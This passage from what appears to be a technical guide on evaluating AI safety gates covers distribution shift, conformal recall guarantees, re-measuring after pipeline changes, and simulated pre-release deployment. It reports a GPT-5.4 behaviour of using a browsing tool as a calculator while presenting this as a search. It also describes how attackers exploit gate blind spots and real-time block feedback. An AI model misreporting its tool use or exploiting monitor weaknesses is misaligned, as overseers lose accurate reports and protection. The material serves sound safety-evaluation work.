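Exchangeability fails when new items differ systematically from the old ones. Suppose a gate catches 97% of ordinary unsafe requests and none of a rare kind that makes up 2% of unsafe requests. Its recall is 95%, and a conformal test would confirm that. If attackers then discover that the rare kind gets through, and it grows to half of unsafe traffic, the same gate's recall falls to about 49%.

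Feedback to attackers speeds this up. The Chinese report on Claude's self-assessment says using the self-assessment to block attacks in real time lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a block shows an attacker which wording to change. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic instead runs the monitor in the background and groups its flags by customer each night. Attackers who don't know they have been flagged have less reason to change their methods, so recall measured on past traffic should stay accurate longer.

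A shift in the data can void a guarantee even without an adversary. Li took classifiers calibrated on one data set and ran them on real network traffic from another. In all 12 combinations tested, the label sets always omitted the true label, even where the classifier's top answer was right 78% of the time. The classifiers had become less confident, so almost no label met the threshold set during calibration, and 96–100% of the sets were empty.

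That failure is at least easy to notice, since counting empty sets requires no labels. A team can watch for similar signs, such as a sudden change in the share of items flagged or in the spread of scores. But the absence of these signs proves little, because an attack that the gate confidently scores as safe barely changes the share or the spread.

All of the items from Twitter posts and Wikipedia text fell within Kotte's joint threshold. Because the scores measure only confidence, this shows that the models stayed confident on unfamiliar text, but not that they were still correct. One of Kotte's checks suggests that even in the original test, the calibration and test sentences weren't quite exchangeable. With a target of 95%, coverage for the name-finding stage averaged 95.0% when Kotte shuffled the two sets together, but was only 90.6% with the actual split. A difference that large is unlikely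 to be chance, so the two sets probably differed in some way. Any team can run this check on its own data with almost no computation.

### What to measure again after a change

Changing one part of a pipeline can invalidate figures for parts that stayed the same. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, its score on one set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9. A new safety classifier had diverted nine of the twelve tasks to another model, and the benchmark scored every diversion as zero. Many people wrongly concluded that the model had got worse. The old score was still a fair measure of the model, but it no longer described what users got.

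The table lists the figures that a team should measure again after each kind of change.

| Change | Measure again | Still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Gate's threshold | Recall, false alarm rate, and the corrector's rates on newly flagged scores | Repair and break rates in score bands that the gate still flags |
| Gate's model | Recall, false alarm rate, repair and break rates, and overlap with other stages | Prevalence |
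| Corrector | Repair and break rates, and the recall of any later check | The gate's recall and false alarm rate |
| Model that the pipeline protects | Prevalence among outputs, and every rate measured on outputs | The gate's rates on users' prompts |
| Mix of traffic | Prevalence and all pooled rates | Rates within a category whose contents are the same as before |
| Definition of an unsafe item | Everything | Saved items, once people have relabelled them |

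The last column assumes that users don't change their behavior when the model or gate changes. But a more capable model attracts new uses, and a stricter gate makes people rephrase their requests, so even the figures that should still hold need a small check. A conformal threshold needs recalculating after any change that affects the scores or the traffic.

When a team replaces a gate, it can compare the old and new versions without knowing the recall of either by running both on the same traffic and having people label only the items on which the gates disagree. Suppose the old gate caught 900 unsafe items. The new one catches 45 that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught, for a total of 925. The new gate's recall is about 3% higher in relative terms, whether the old gate's was 90% or 47%. The comparison also covers false alarms and takes far fewer labels than measuring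 each gate separately.

### Replaying traffic before release

Many of these figures are most useful before a new model or safeguard goes live, when it has no traffic yet. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to use an older model's traffic instead. The new model rewrites the last reply in recent conversations with the older model, as in the harassment estimate for GPT-5.4, and automatic graders label the results. After release, the same graders run on real traffic to show how accurate the forecast was.

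OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, including disallowed content and deception about tool use. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, a behaviour's rate changed at least 1.5-fold after release and OpenAI could compare the simulation with its usual set of difficult prompts. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

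In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.4, assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did nearly as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 that hardly changed. This kind of simulation is therefore most useful as a warning that a behaviour is about to change.

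The simulation made its largest error on a behaviour in which GPT-5.4 used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

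Better simulation of tools is possible but takes work. For coding agents, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools. A detector could easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones until OpenAI gave the imitating model the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to some live information. The detector then did no better than chance.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure events that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles ten million messages a day could have nearly 50 such events daily without the replay detecting any. The study also left out business customers, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files, and replaced only one reply per conversation.

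Using the same graders before and after release brings back verification bias. A kind of harm they can't recognise will be missing from both the forecast and the result, and the two will still agree. Williams and colleagues note that their rates come from fixed graders that may be imperfect. People therefore still have to read a sample of the replies the graders passed.

A safety team can replay stored requests through a new gate and corrector. This gives a good estimate of the share of items flagged, the false alarm rate on ordinary requests and the number of cases reviewers will receive. It also supplies real flagged items for measuring the break rate.

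Recall is harder to measure by replaying stored conversations, because the old safeguards shaped them. If the old gate ended a conversation at the third message, the log has no fourth message to test, even though a more lenient gate would have let the user send one. The logs also contain only attacks that people thought worth trying against the old system. Red-teamers can try new attacks before release, but the attacks that real users will settle on appear only in live traffic. Reviewers should therefore start reading a random sample of passed items on the first day. At 100 items a day, they need a month to read 3,000, and even if they find no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.
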